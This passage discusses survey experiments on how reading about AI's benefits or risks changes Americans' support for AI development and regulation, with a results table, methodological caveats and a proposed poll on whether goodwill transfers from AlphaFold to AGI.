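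Longer messages did more in an experiment on about 3,000 Americans in May 2024. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, including more accurate diagnosis and personalised treatment. Another read about its risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Everyone then answered on scales from 1 to 7. Compared with the control group:

| Measure | After reading about benefits | After reading about risks |
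|---|---|---|
| Expecting AI to affect jobs, health care and other areas of life for the better | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for further development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |

The article on benefits moved support by about 4% of the scale, and the one on risks moved it by 11%. A company that advertises cures would therefore change support less than a critic who warns of dangers, at least when people read only one side.

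The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group was given no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read. The researchers also report the same numbers for support as for whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which may be a copying error. They asked their questions straight after the reading, so the effects may have faded within days.

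A claim about one specific benefit may do more to weaken support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to see positive or negative claims about AI's effect on the environment. They found that the positive claim lowered support for regulating AI. If that result holds up, climate promises from Google and others could help prevent regulation even when the environmental benefits come from narrow tools.

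*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI's risks on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk had the least. Cures do little to address worries about jobs and children. They also don't address the concern Pew heard most often from people who rated AI's risks as high, which was that AI would make people lazy, dependent or less connected to one another.

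None of these experiments tested a claim about AlphaFold or a promised cure, so the critics' claim that companies transfer goodwill from narrow AI to general AI remains unproven. An inexpensive poll could test it. A pollster could tell one random group about AlphaFold, tell a second the same story but add that AlphaFold can only predict the structures of molecules, and tell a third nothing. The pollster would then ask everyone whether companies should build AGI. If the first group were more supportive than the third, goodwill would be transferring. If the first group were more supportive than the third but the second group were not, the transfer would depend on people not knowing what kind of AI AlphaFold is.
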